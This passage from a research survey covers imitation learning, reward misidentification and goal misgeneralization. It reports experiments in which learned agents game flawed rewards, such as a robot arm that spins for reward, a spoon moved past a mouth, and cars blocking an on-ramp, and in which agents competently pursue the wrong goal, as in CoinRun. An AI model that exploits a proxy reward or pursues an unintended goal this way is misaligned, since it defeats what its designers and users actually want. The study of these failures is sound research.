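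Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute de Haan and colleagues' diagnosis. In the benchmarks with the added action, the learner can see every variable that matters, so cloning would find the expert's policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation. In their view, the failures come from limited data or a network that can't represent the expert's policy, either of which makes some error unavoidable. The learner then relies on features, such as its previous action, that predict well in the demonstrations but change once its own mistakes feed back into them. They agree that cloning would fail even with unlimited data if a cause were hidden.

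By this account, enough varied recordings could in principle teach a network to ignore the brake light, but no number of them would stop a clone from latching in the causal bandit.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes of *covariate shift*, the change in inputs that occurs when the learner rather than the expert is acting:

- In the *easy* regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. Cloning works with enough data.
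- In the *hard* regime, it can't, and it also reaches states that the expert never visits. Errors can grow with the square of the episode length unless the expert answers new queries.
- In the *Goldilocks* regime, the learner still can't match the expert exactly, but she visits every state at least occasionally. A simulator can then replace the queries.

ALICE is a family of algorithms proposed for the Goldilocks regime. The simplest version runs the current policy in the simulator to see where it goes, then gives more weight to demonstrations from those places. If the policy spends 10% of its time near the kerb and the commuter spent 0.1%, each of her frames from there counts 100 times as much. If the weights are accurate, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. The method needs no new labels from the expert and no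 learned reward.

Spencer and colleagues couldn't show this advantage on the standard benchmarks because plain cloning already scored nearly as well as the expert. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 3,258 on Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,554. On MountainCar, it scored −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, while the expert scored −99.6. This conflicts with the results of de Haan and colleagues, who found a clear drop on the same task after adding the previous action. Spencer and colleagues attribute their better results to stronger optimisation and different networks. However, in a walking task, adding the previous action lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451, with a wide spread between runs. They don't report Hopper results with the previous action added.

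### What is left for the reward

The methods combine practice and rewards in different ways. The table includes adversarial IRL (AIRL), which keeps its reward for use under new dynamics.

| Method | Learner acts during training | Expert gives new labels | Learns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | no | no | no |
| DAgger | yes | yes | no |
| ALICE, reweighting version | yes, in a simulator | no | no |
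| GAIL | yes | no | only as a training signal |
| AIRL | yes | no | yes |

DAgger learns no reward and still overcomes latching, so when an IRL method overcomes it, at least part of the credit belongs to interaction. The main theorem of Swamy and colleagues also separates the interactive methods from cloning. It guarantees that for DAgger and for reward-matching methods such as GAIL and maximum entropy IRL, the long-run average shortfall depends only on the errors they still make after a long time. The guarantee for cloning adds up all the errors, including the early ones, and Swamy and colleagues show that for some tasks it can't be much improved.

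The reward may still help by sparing the expert from labelling thousands of unfamiliar states, as GAIL does, which may matter a great deal if each label takes up a person's time. But ALICE's reweighting would also avoid that labelling in the Goldilocks regime, if it works as well in practice as in theory. An experiment could measure how much the reward adds by giving a reward-learning method and a reward-free one the same practice, simulator and demonstrations. None of these comparisons does that, because Swamy and colleagues' running tasks include no reward-learning method, and de Haan and colleagues' DAgger received labels that their GAIL did not.

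Interaction also has requirements. The guarantees for on-policy methods assume that the history eventually identifies the hidden context. If the bandit's feedback were wrong half the time, no number of pulls would reveal the correct arm. These methods are also useful only if mistakes are recoverable. A wrong pull in the bandit wastes one turn, but a policy that slips on a cliff path may not get a second chance. Even if its probability of slipping at step t falls as 1/(t + 1), it has only a 1% chance of still being on the path after 99 steps. Spencer and colleagues show that in tasks where nobody could recover from a mistake, DAgger's worst case is as bad as cloning's.

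A more basic limit is that practice can break only those correlations that depend on what the policy does, such as the brake light or the choice of bridge. If the learner practises on the commuter's street, the crossing guard's yellow van is there whenever children cross, however well or badly the learner drives. With DAgger, the expert tells it to slow down, and the van is in every such frame. With GAIL, a policy that slows for the van produces the same states and actions as one that slows for the children, so the discriminator can't penalise it. (A discriminator can also pick up spurious features of its own.)

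The same is true of the misleading compass in the ant maze, which did no harm until the wind changed. More training in the old wind would have done little to reduce a policy's reliance on the compass.

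## How inferred rewards come to depend on spurious correlates

Premise 4, that inferring a reward avoids the dependence on spurious correlates, looks doubtful in the yellow van case because the van and the children always appear together in the recordings. A wrong reward can also do a kind of damage that a clone with the same confusion usually doesn't, because an optimiser searches for whatever gets a high reward.

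### One clean room and ten bags

Suppose a robot learns to clean a room from recordings of a person doing it. Let x be 1 if the room is clean and 0 if it isn't, and let z be the number of full rubbish bags by the door. Every recording starts with a dirty room and no bag and ends with a clean room and one bag, so x and z are always equal. The true reward is x, but the reward

R(x, z) = 0.7x + 0.3z

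gives every recorded state the same score as x does, so nothing in the recordings counts against it. A learner doesn't need bad luck to end up with a reward like this. If a linear model starts with both weights at zero, training changes them by the same amount at every step, because the two inputs are identical. It finishes with 0.5 on each.

In a new setting, the yard holds ten full bags, and the robot has time either to clean the room or to carry all the bags to the door. Cleaning leads to x = z = 1, which scores 1. Carrying the bags leads to x = 0 and z = 10, which scores 3 by the learned reward and 0 by the true one. A robot that optimises the learned reward therefore carries the bags and leaves the room dirty. If the two weights sum to one, this happens whenever the weight on z is above 0.1.

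A clone can depend on the bags too. The demonstrator always stopped once there was a bag by the door, so the clone might stop whenever it sees one. If somebody has already left a bag there, the room stays dirty, which is just as bad by the true reward. But the clone has no reason to fetch bags, because it never learned that more of them are better. It fails when something else breaks the correlation between bags and a clean room, whereas the optimiser breaks that correlation through its own actions whenever doing so raises the score.

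### Accurate rewards and failed tasks

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found failures of this kind in simulated robots. They use the term *reward misidentification* for cases where the learned reward predicts held-out data well, but optimising it gives poor behaviour by the true reward. In their Reacher task, a two-jointed arm must reach a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth on a spoon, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

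Tien and colleagues learned rewards from comparisons between trajectories rather than from demonstrations. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward, then replaced some fraction of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories of very different quality, or 52,326 pairs, and they used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair. They trained a small network on these labels to predict reward, using the Bradley–Terry model, then used reinforcement learning to train a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

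The table compares that policy with one trained on the true reward. Test accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the learned reward ranked correctly. The last two columns show each policy's score under the learned reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned score, policy from learned reward | Learned score, policy from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
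| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In all three tasks, the policy that failed more often has the higher learned score. Reinforcement learning did what it was supposed to do, and the fault lay in the reward. (The opposite also happens. In the game CoinRun, agents with a correct reward for getting a coin can learn to run to the right instead, if the coin is always there during training.)

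The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. Angular velocity was slightly correlated with the true reward in the training data, so the reward network gave it a small positive weight. None of the training trajectories showed the arm spinning that fast, and at such speeds even a small weight adds a lot to the learned reward.

In the feeding task, by contrast, the correlate was a relevant feature that the learned reward used wrongly. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted success about as well as the absolute distance did. The learned reward kept rising as the signed distance fell, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

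More comparisons didn't reliably help. When the number of comparisons for Reacher increased from 780 to 52,326, the learned reward's test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true return of the resulting policy fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The policy trained on the true reward got −5.6. HalfCheetah was an exception, as the reward learned from the largest dataset was clearly higher for the good policy than for the one that reinforcement learning had found. Tien and colleagues attribute this to HalfCheetah's very simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a direct input to the network.

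### Distractors, mistakes and hidden food

Tien and colleagues then tested which conditions made misidentification worse. Reacher's inputs included joint angles and angular velocities, which do not affect its true reward. Performance improved drastically when they removed these distractors, and worsened almost in proportion to the number they left in. Removing distractors had no effect on performance in Feeding, as one would expect if the main error involves the distance to the mouth.

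Labelling errors also did a lot of harm. One simulated user mislabelled just under 3% of the pairs by choosing the worse trajectory, mostly when the two were close in quality. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5% that was trained on less data.

To locate the errors, they used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. On the states in the Feeding comparisons, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 versus 0.165). On the states that the policies reached during reinforcement learning, the reward learned from noisy labels was further from the true reward (0.164 versus 0.130).

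The most awkward result for reward inference came from a version of Feeding in which the robot couldn't observe the food, only such things as the positions of the spoon and the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward with this limited view succeeded 99% of the time. A policy trained on a reward learned from the same view succeeded 4% of the time, because it brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. When the reward model could observe the food, success was 97%. (This is higher than the 60% in the table, probably because the reward network was larger, which helped in Feeding but not consistently elsewhere.) In such a task, a copied policy has the information it needs to act well, but a learned reward has too little to judge whether the robot succeeded.

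Some tasks also depend on a feature that the network fails to learn. In a scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model had all the inputs needed to compute this, but neither more data nor a larger network produced a policy that could scratch. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred.

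None of these experiments included a behavioural clone. They show that premise 4 can fail badly, but not that cloning would have done better.

### A small error and a large loss

Held-out accuracy is a poor indicator of these problems. The *regret* of a learned reward is how much true reward a learner loses by optimising it instead of the true one. In the cleaning example, the regret is 1, the whole value of a clean room.

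If a learned reward is wrong by at most δ for every possible outcome, the regret is at most 2δ, because at worst it scores the best outcome too low by δ and the chosen one too high by δ. But a test on held-out data measures the average error over the outcomes in the data. Suppose that one recording in 10,000 shows a dirty room with ten bags by the door, and that the learned reward is off by 3 there and correct everywhere else. The optimiser still chooses the bags every time, even though the average error is only 0.0003 and accuracy on pairs is at least 99.98%, since at most about two pairs in 10,000 include such a recording.

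An outcome that makes up a fraction p of the data can therefore have an error of ε/p while the average error is only ε. If every outcome makes up at least p of the data, the regret can't exceed 2ε/p, so low error guarantees low regret only if it is low compared with the rarest outcome's share of the data. With p at one in 10,000, the average error must be below 0.00005 for the bound to rule out losing the whole value of the clean room. The bound doesn't cover outcomes that never occur in the data.

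Researchers have found the same gap in language models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it, and reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points to one likely reason, which is that benchmarks usually measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but during training the reward model scores answers that the current policy writes. If longer answers tended to win the comparisons, for instance, the policy might soon write answers longer than any in the benchmark.

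### From comparisons to demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is partly protected in a way that learning from a fixed set of comparisons is not, because most IRL methods optimise a policy while they fit the reward. Suppose the ten bags were in the yard during the person's demonstrations and she had the same choice as the robot. Under the reward 0.7x + 0.3z, maximum entropy IRL makes fetching the bags about 7.4 times as likely as cleaning, so the modelled person ends up with about nine bags on average. The real person ended up with one each time, so the algorithm lowers the weight on z.

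IRL can correct the reward here because the demonstrator could have fetched the bags and didn't. If the yard was empty during the demonstrations, nothing the demonstrator did could have separated x from z, and the error in the reward goes unnoticed until the robot works in a house with full bags outside. IRL can therefore correct only for correlations that the demonstrator could have broken. It couldn't do so in the commuter's case, because the commuter couldn't make the children cross without the van.

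The protection also assumes that the learner matches features exactly. In adversarial methods such as GAIL, the reward comes from a neural-network discriminator instead. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that irrelevant details of the images can dominate this reward. Early in training, the learner performs poorly, so the discriminator can identify it by its behaviour. As the learner improves, its behaviour looks more like the demonstrator's, and the discriminator has to rely more on other differences between the two sets of images.

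In one task used by Żołna and colleagues, a simulated robot arm learned from 100 human demonstrations to lift a red block. GAIL did well, especially with an addition that ended each episode once the robot seemed to be succeeding. When they put two irrelevant blocks on the table, the cloned policy did about as well as before, but the reward for GAIL with early termination fell from about 165 out of 200 to about 30. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration. GAIL did much better when training episodes started from those same positions, because the discriminator could no longer use them to distinguish the learner from the demonstrations.

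Memorising block positions is closer to overfitting than to causal confusion, under the distinction drawn earlier for policies, because new demonstrations would have the blocks in other places. In another test, the demonstrator's gripper was a different colour from the learner's in every image, a difference that more demonstrations wouldn't remove. GAIL did worse there too. With both the changed colour and the extra blocks, plain GAIL never started to learn, while the colour didn't affect the behaviour-cloned policy.

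This failure differs from the spinning arm because the robot can't repaint its gripper to gain reward from the spurious feature. It gets a low reward whatever it does, so it loses the signal for lifting the block. De Haan and colleagues had concluded from the Hopper task that causal confusion wasn't an issue for GAIL, but the spurious feature there was the previous action, which changes with the learner's behaviour.

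The proposed remedy, TRAIL, uses frames that contain almost no task behaviour, such as the first ten of each episode. If the discriminator can distinguish the demonstrator's early frames from the learner's, it must be using something irrelevant, so training discourages that distinction. With the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180. It also reached the demonstrators' level on four standard manipulation tasks, while cloning partly solved one of them. The learned reward therefore did much worse than a copied policy until the discriminator stopped using irrelevant details, and much better afterwards. The designer still has to know which frames are irrelevant to the task.

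*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) describes a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background. If a camera operator used the classifier's output as a guide, they might end up filming scenery with no animal in it. The paper's method pools demonstrations from several sources and penalises the discriminator for using features whose relation to the label differs between sources.

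The penalty usually improved performance on simulated walking and running tasks. With one version of GAIL, it raised a four-legged robot's average return from 2,163 to 4,291, about the level of the demonstrations. These results are weaker evidence about spurious correlates, because the experiments don't isolate one or change the conditions after training. Results also vary widely between runs. Ovinnikov and Buhmann report a consistent benefit in a simpler navigation task, but one of the four GAIL settings did better without the penalty than with it at any strength.

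### Rewards that can't train a new policy

Premise 2 requires that a learner can optimise the inferred reward anew when conditions change. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a new policy can learn from a learned reward when conditions stay the same, which is an easier requirement. In the usual procedure for learning from comparisons, a policy (the *sampler*) produces trajectories, a person or program compares them, the reward model is trained on the comparisons, and the sampler trains on the new reward. McKinney and colleagues froze the finished reward and used it to train a second policy, the *relearner*, from scratch. A relearning failure occurs when the relearner performs badly under the true reward.

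In HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied the sampler's total training from one million to eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training improved the sampler but made the relearners worse. With eight million steps, nearly all the compared trajectories were good. They suggest that the reward model then learned to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but learned little about the flailing of an untrained policy, which is where a relearner starts.

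The second environment has two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The sampler seldom went outside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room, and single reward networks sometimes scored parts of it higher than anywhere inside. Some relearners went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward networks removed these failures because the networks made different errors in the outside room. Averaging barely changed the sampler's performance, so evaluating only the sampler would not have revealed the problem.

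McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward works only for the policy trained alongside it is really a way of learning policies. It may be a good one, but such a reward gives no grounds for expecting transfer. Their environments are simple, and the effect of longer sampler training didn't appear in the two-room environment, so they don't claim that the remedies would work at a larger scale. The retraining test is easy to apply elsewhere, as long as somebody can judge the relearner's behaviour.

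### Reading a reward directly

An advantage of an explicit reward is that people can examine it before any policy acts on it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that such checks should become more useful as agents become more capable, since agents' goals may stay fairly simple while how they pursue those goals becomes harder to follow. They made saliency maps, which show how much each part of the input affects the reward, and then tested their guesses about the reward on hand-built inputs.

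Michaud and colleagues trained one reward network on a small grid in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network learned directly from the true reward values, which should be easier than learning from human data. Its saliency map suggested that it had learned the rule "output 0 if a goal block is visible, and 1 otherwise". This rule was always correct in training, because the agent covers the block when it arrives. The network's output was close to 1 when the researchers deleted the goal from the image, and close to 0 when they added a second goal and placed the agent on one of the two.

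In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mainly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the learned reward depended on the ball instead.

However, we can't tell how much harm a spurious feature will do just by finding it. In a grid with two goals, the faulty reward gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for being anywhere else. Goals still got the highest reward, and policies trained on it did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. It would fail in a grid with an object that deletes the goals, since the agent would then head for that object. In Seaquest, removing the score display made the learned reward much noisier and lowered the return of the policy trained on it from 712 to 540. But the return of a policy trained on the true reward also fell,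 from 1,746 to 934, so removing the display would have caused at least part of the drop even if the learned reward had no fault.

Michaud and colleagues warn that such inspection could give engineers a false sense of security, because it can miss problems. Their examples are small enough for a person to guess the rule from a picture.

### Asking about the cases that matter

A learner can also request comparisons that would distinguish the real feature from the correlate. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks to test this. In some tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. If the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, the water becomes calm only there, so a reward model can mistake calm water for success, and a policy trained on that reward can learn to stop anywhere.

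Chen and colleagues' method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of trajectories. It repeatedly selects the unranked trajectory whose position in the list would give the most information about the reward, then uses a few queries to find that position. On a task with lava, IMPEC's average return over five runs was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning, whose results varied greatly depending on whether the reward model had learned the spurious goal. IMPEC had the highest average on five of the six tasks, and all methods did poorly on the sixth. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Two other active methods were often no better than the baseline.

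IMPEC chooses from existing trajectories, so it can help only if some of them break the correlation. In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues added comparisons with new trajectories from the policy in training, ten in each of 50 rounds. Test error stayed low and performance stayed poor, although one might expect a spinning arm to soon lose its comparisons. They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the states in the training data, but it learned to exploit the network that calculated the penalty, and performance got worse.

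*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) had more success with new comparisons. Its method starts with a flawed, hand-written reward. In one example, self-driving cars rewarded for the average speed of traffic learn to block an on-ramp so that nobody else can join the highway. In each round, the method optimises the current reward, collects comparisons between the resulting behaviour and that of a *reference policy*, and learns a correction to add to the original reward.

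The correction stays close to zero where the original reward already ranks a pair correctly. Where that reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the score of the worse trajectory. In the cleaning example, a person would say that one clean room (score 1) is better than ten bags (score 3). Raising the clean room's score to 4 would fix that comparison, but twenty bags would still rank higher, with a score of 6. Lowering the score for fetching bags is more likely to correct both rankings.

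On four benchmarks (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin doses and a small gardening task), this method had matched or beaten every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, by the end of training. The repaired rewards also passed a retraining test with new random seeds, but performance on the insulin task eventually got worse with much longer optimisation. The comparisons came from the true reward rather than from people, and nobody has shown that the method repairs rewards inferred from demonstrations.

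In three of the four benchmarks, the reference policy was a behavioural clone. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that once the optimised policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. These assumptions include error-free comparisons of every pair of trajectories that the two policies can produce. The method also did well with a random reference policy, so a clone isn't essential, but cloning the demonstrator is an easy way to get a baseline that the optimised policy should at least match.

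This kind of repair fixes only mistakes that show up in the policy's behaviour, so it wouldn't correct a penalty for speeding near yellow vans as long as the vans and the children still appear together.

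## Goal misgeneralization: a competent policy with the wrong goal

Suppose a learner correctly infers the commuter's reward, which penalises speed near children and ignores yellow vans. The learner still has to train a policy on that reward. If the policy is trained only on a street where the van is present whenever children cross, it can earn the full reward while pursuing a different goal, which is to slow down for the van.

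*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, the best known of which uses a video game.

### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning on 100,000 computer-generated levels. It earned 10 points only for reaching the coin, so the reward matched what they wanted. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

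The success rate partly hides this failure, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, while a script that only moved or jumped right got it in 55.5%. They think the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the agent passed the coin and then jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

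When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, Langosco and colleagues saw far fewer of these failures, and more randomisation reduced them further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment but varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of each level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

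Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. A mouse agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner kept going there after the cheese moved. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agent relied on location until the region was quite large. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training reward was correct but was consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape.

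In a third maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

### What the definition requires

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the *intended objective*, R, which is the reward the designer trains on, from the *behavioural objective*, R′, which the policy seems to pursue. Goal misgeneralization occurs when some aspect of the environment changes and the policy still acts capably but gets a low reward under R because it appears to optimise R′ instead.

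To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ. The first treats it as the work of an agent with some unknown reward, and averages over the possibilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(R) · p(τ | R),

where η(R) is the prior probability of reward R. The second, p_dev(τ), averages in the same way over "devices", which are fixed rules that map observations to actions without any goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward under R is low and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average.

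They checked this on hand-built trajectories in a grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the trajectories that headed efficiently for the goal's old location. The probability was 0.07 for trajectories that wandered at random unless they met a memorised path. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers have to judge behaviour more informally in games like CoinRun.

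Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any learning system, including one that has never received a reward. It also requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little fine-tuning or a different prompt would get it to do so. They call this account of capability provisional. Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal explicitly.

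A policy must remain competent for its failure to count as goal misgeneralization rather than an ordinary breakdown. A policy that gets stuck in a corner because its camera is upside down is no longer competent, and no goal explains its behavior.

Causal confusion is a learner's reliance on the wrong cues, which can lead it to pursue the wrong goal competently, a failure called goal misgeneralization. The two often occur together, as when a policy uses the end of the level as a stand-in for the coin. But a cloned driver that never brakes because its dashboard light never comes on is causally confused without pursuing any recognisable goal.

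In reward misidentification, the learned reward itself is wrong. The simulated arm that learned to spin instead of reaching its target scored very well on its training reward, whereas the CoinRun agent scores poorly on its training reward once the coin moves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both errors can occur in one system if the designer specifies the goal imperfectly and the policy then generalises badly from it.

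### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues found one case in an existing agent, without designing an environment to produce the failure. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order if the partner disappeared.

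The agent's partner was then replaced with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it around the obstacles just as skilfully and was penalized repeatedly. It did far worse than a random policy, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent's input included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following and explore.

In another case, the agent's own success changed its situation. An agent on a grid earned a point for each apple and lost one when a monster hit it. Shields earned nothing, but each could destroy one monster. Shah and colleagues trained the agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. Once it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained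 on 200-step episodes. Acting in the environment during training therefore helps only if the episodes are long enough to reach the situations the agent will face when tested.

### Where a wrong feature can enter

In behavioural cloning, the learner picks up a spurious correlate while learning to map observations to actions, as when a clone learns to slow down for the van. Reward inference replaces that step with two: inferring a reward from the data and training a policy on it. In the first step, the learner can wrongly infer a penalty for speeding near vans. Even if the inferred reward concerns only children, the policy trained on it can still learn to slow down for vans.

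*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a language-model agent that learned to rely on a spurious correlate when choosing tools during reinforcement learning. The agent could search the web or run Python code. In training, a pair of answer tags accompanied factual questions, which the agent typically solved by searching. When the researchers added the same tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web instead of running code.

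Shah and colleagues illustrate an error between the data and the reward with an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. Her true reward is −1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night. She once chose a non-stop night flight that cost 7 over a night flight with one stop that cost 4 and a daytime flight with one stop that cost 8. The three flights score −10, −12 and −13 under her reward, so she chose the best one.

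A reward of +1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and +2 for flying at night scores them at 9, 1 and 3, so it also explains her choice, as well as the other choice in the assistant's data. But given a choice between a cheap daytime flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop, an assistant with this reward will book the night flight.

Shah and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralization because the assistant as a whole competently pursues the wrong goal. It also fits the definition of reward misidentification, because the reward is wrong while the search for the best flight works perfectly. The label depends on whether one considers the whole assistant or only the reward inside it.

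### Whether inference only moves the problem

The flight example supports the claim that inferring a reward relocates the dependence on spurious correlates rather than removing it. Alice's recorded choices fit both rewards, and inferring a reward doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to this ambiguity in IRL.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a lemma about two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation. If pursuing one goal is very bad for the other in some situation outside training, then training can produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal there. The lemma does not show that this is likely. *GIFT* (2026), which studies robots that learn rewards from people, warns that a learned reward may respond unpredictably to objects absent from the demonstrations.

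Moving the error may also make it more harmful once an optimiser acts on it. A clone that had learned only "take the non-stop flight" would sometimes choose the cheap daytime one by luck, while the assistant reliably picks the worst one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about agents that plan with a learned reward and a learned world model. A more accurate world model would normally improve generalisation, but if the reward is biased, it can do harm by making the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

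When several features fit the training data equally well, a learner's *inductive biases*, its tendencies to prefer some patterns over others, help determine which feature it uses. For example, a reward network might favour the coin where a policy network favours running right.

Langosco and colleagues' experiments offer a rough test of this idea. Their training method used an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. The two shared most of a network and learned from the same experience. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, and its estimates hardly changed when the coin was visible. So their biases did differ, but neither had learned to value the coin. (A critic isn't a reward model, so this is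 only indirect evidence about inferred rewards.)

It is also hard to predict what such biases will favour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then let them choose between two objects. The choices were fairly consistent. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

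Shape tended to matter more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour, preferring the yellow gem to the red line. When Brown and Young trained agents on one goal and then another, the agents kept preferences for features of the first goal. This suggests that training on a correct reward may not erase a goal that the policy learned earlier.

Researchers can also change the biases of a cloned policy. Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, penalise a clone for reacting inconsistently to the same change in nearby states. For example, if moving a banana doesn't affect how the robot closes a coffee machine in one position, it shouldn't affect how the robot closes it in a slightly different position. On three tasks with a real robot arm, the penalty raised a policy's average success rate from 18% to 57% without new data.

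A policy trained on an inferred reward has the right goal only if both inference and training find the right feature. If each did so 90% of the time, independently of the other, the policy would have the right goal 81% of the time, which is worse than a clone that finds the right feature 90% of the time.

However, a good reward makes errors in the second step easier to fix. It can score behaviour on a street where children cross without a van, even if nobody recorded the commuter there. A cloned policy would need new demonstrations to correct such errors. Similarly, randomly placed coins helped the CoinRun agent because its reward still identified the right outcome in the new levels. The relocation claim is therefore most convincing when the inferred reward is wrong.

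### Checking the reward before using it

People can also catch a wrong reward by inspecting it before use. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. ACE compared the original training data with unlabelled images from 50 levels in which the coin had moved, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person could then look at a high-scoring image for each reward and choose the correct reward.

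After further training in the new levels on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. An agent that maximised the average of the two candidate rewards, without a human choosing between them, got it in 65.4%. The standard agent had no practice in the new levels, so some of the gain may come from practice. Armstrong and colleagues tested only this one game, where a person can easily tell the two candidate goals apart.

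A policy can sometimes be readable too. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees. In one grid environment, the goal and a patch of lava stayed in the same places throughout training, and the tree showed that the policy had solved this layout without learning to seek the goal in general. Inspecting the reward couldn't have revealed this failure or the one in CoinRun, because both rewards were correct.

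### Whether a clone can have the wrong goal

Suppose a skilled player records playthroughs of thousands of CoinRun levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. If a clone trained on these recordings learns to get past the obstacles and run right, it will probably do the same in levels where the coin is elsewhere. This is goal misgeneralization by Shah and colleagues' definition, even though nobody trained the clone on a reward.

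Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills. Many clones don't get such training. They learn from narrow demonstrations, drift into situations they can't handle, and fail clumsily instead of competently pursuing a wrong goal. More varied demonstrations should make clones more competent, and so better able to pursue a wrong goal.

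Some robots already seem to pursue the wrong goal competently, such as those that reached for a can of coke instead of the spoon. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a cloned policy pulled a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically. The right choice depended on whether another book lay on top, but in the demonstrations each movement appeared more often with a particular background colour. In tests with the background that usually went with horizontal pulls, the policy often pulled horizontally and made the top book fall. It succeeded 44% of the time, and rebalancing the demonstrations raised this to 84%. This policy arguably had the right goal but chose the wrong way to achieve it, so the coke can is a clearer example of a wrong goal.

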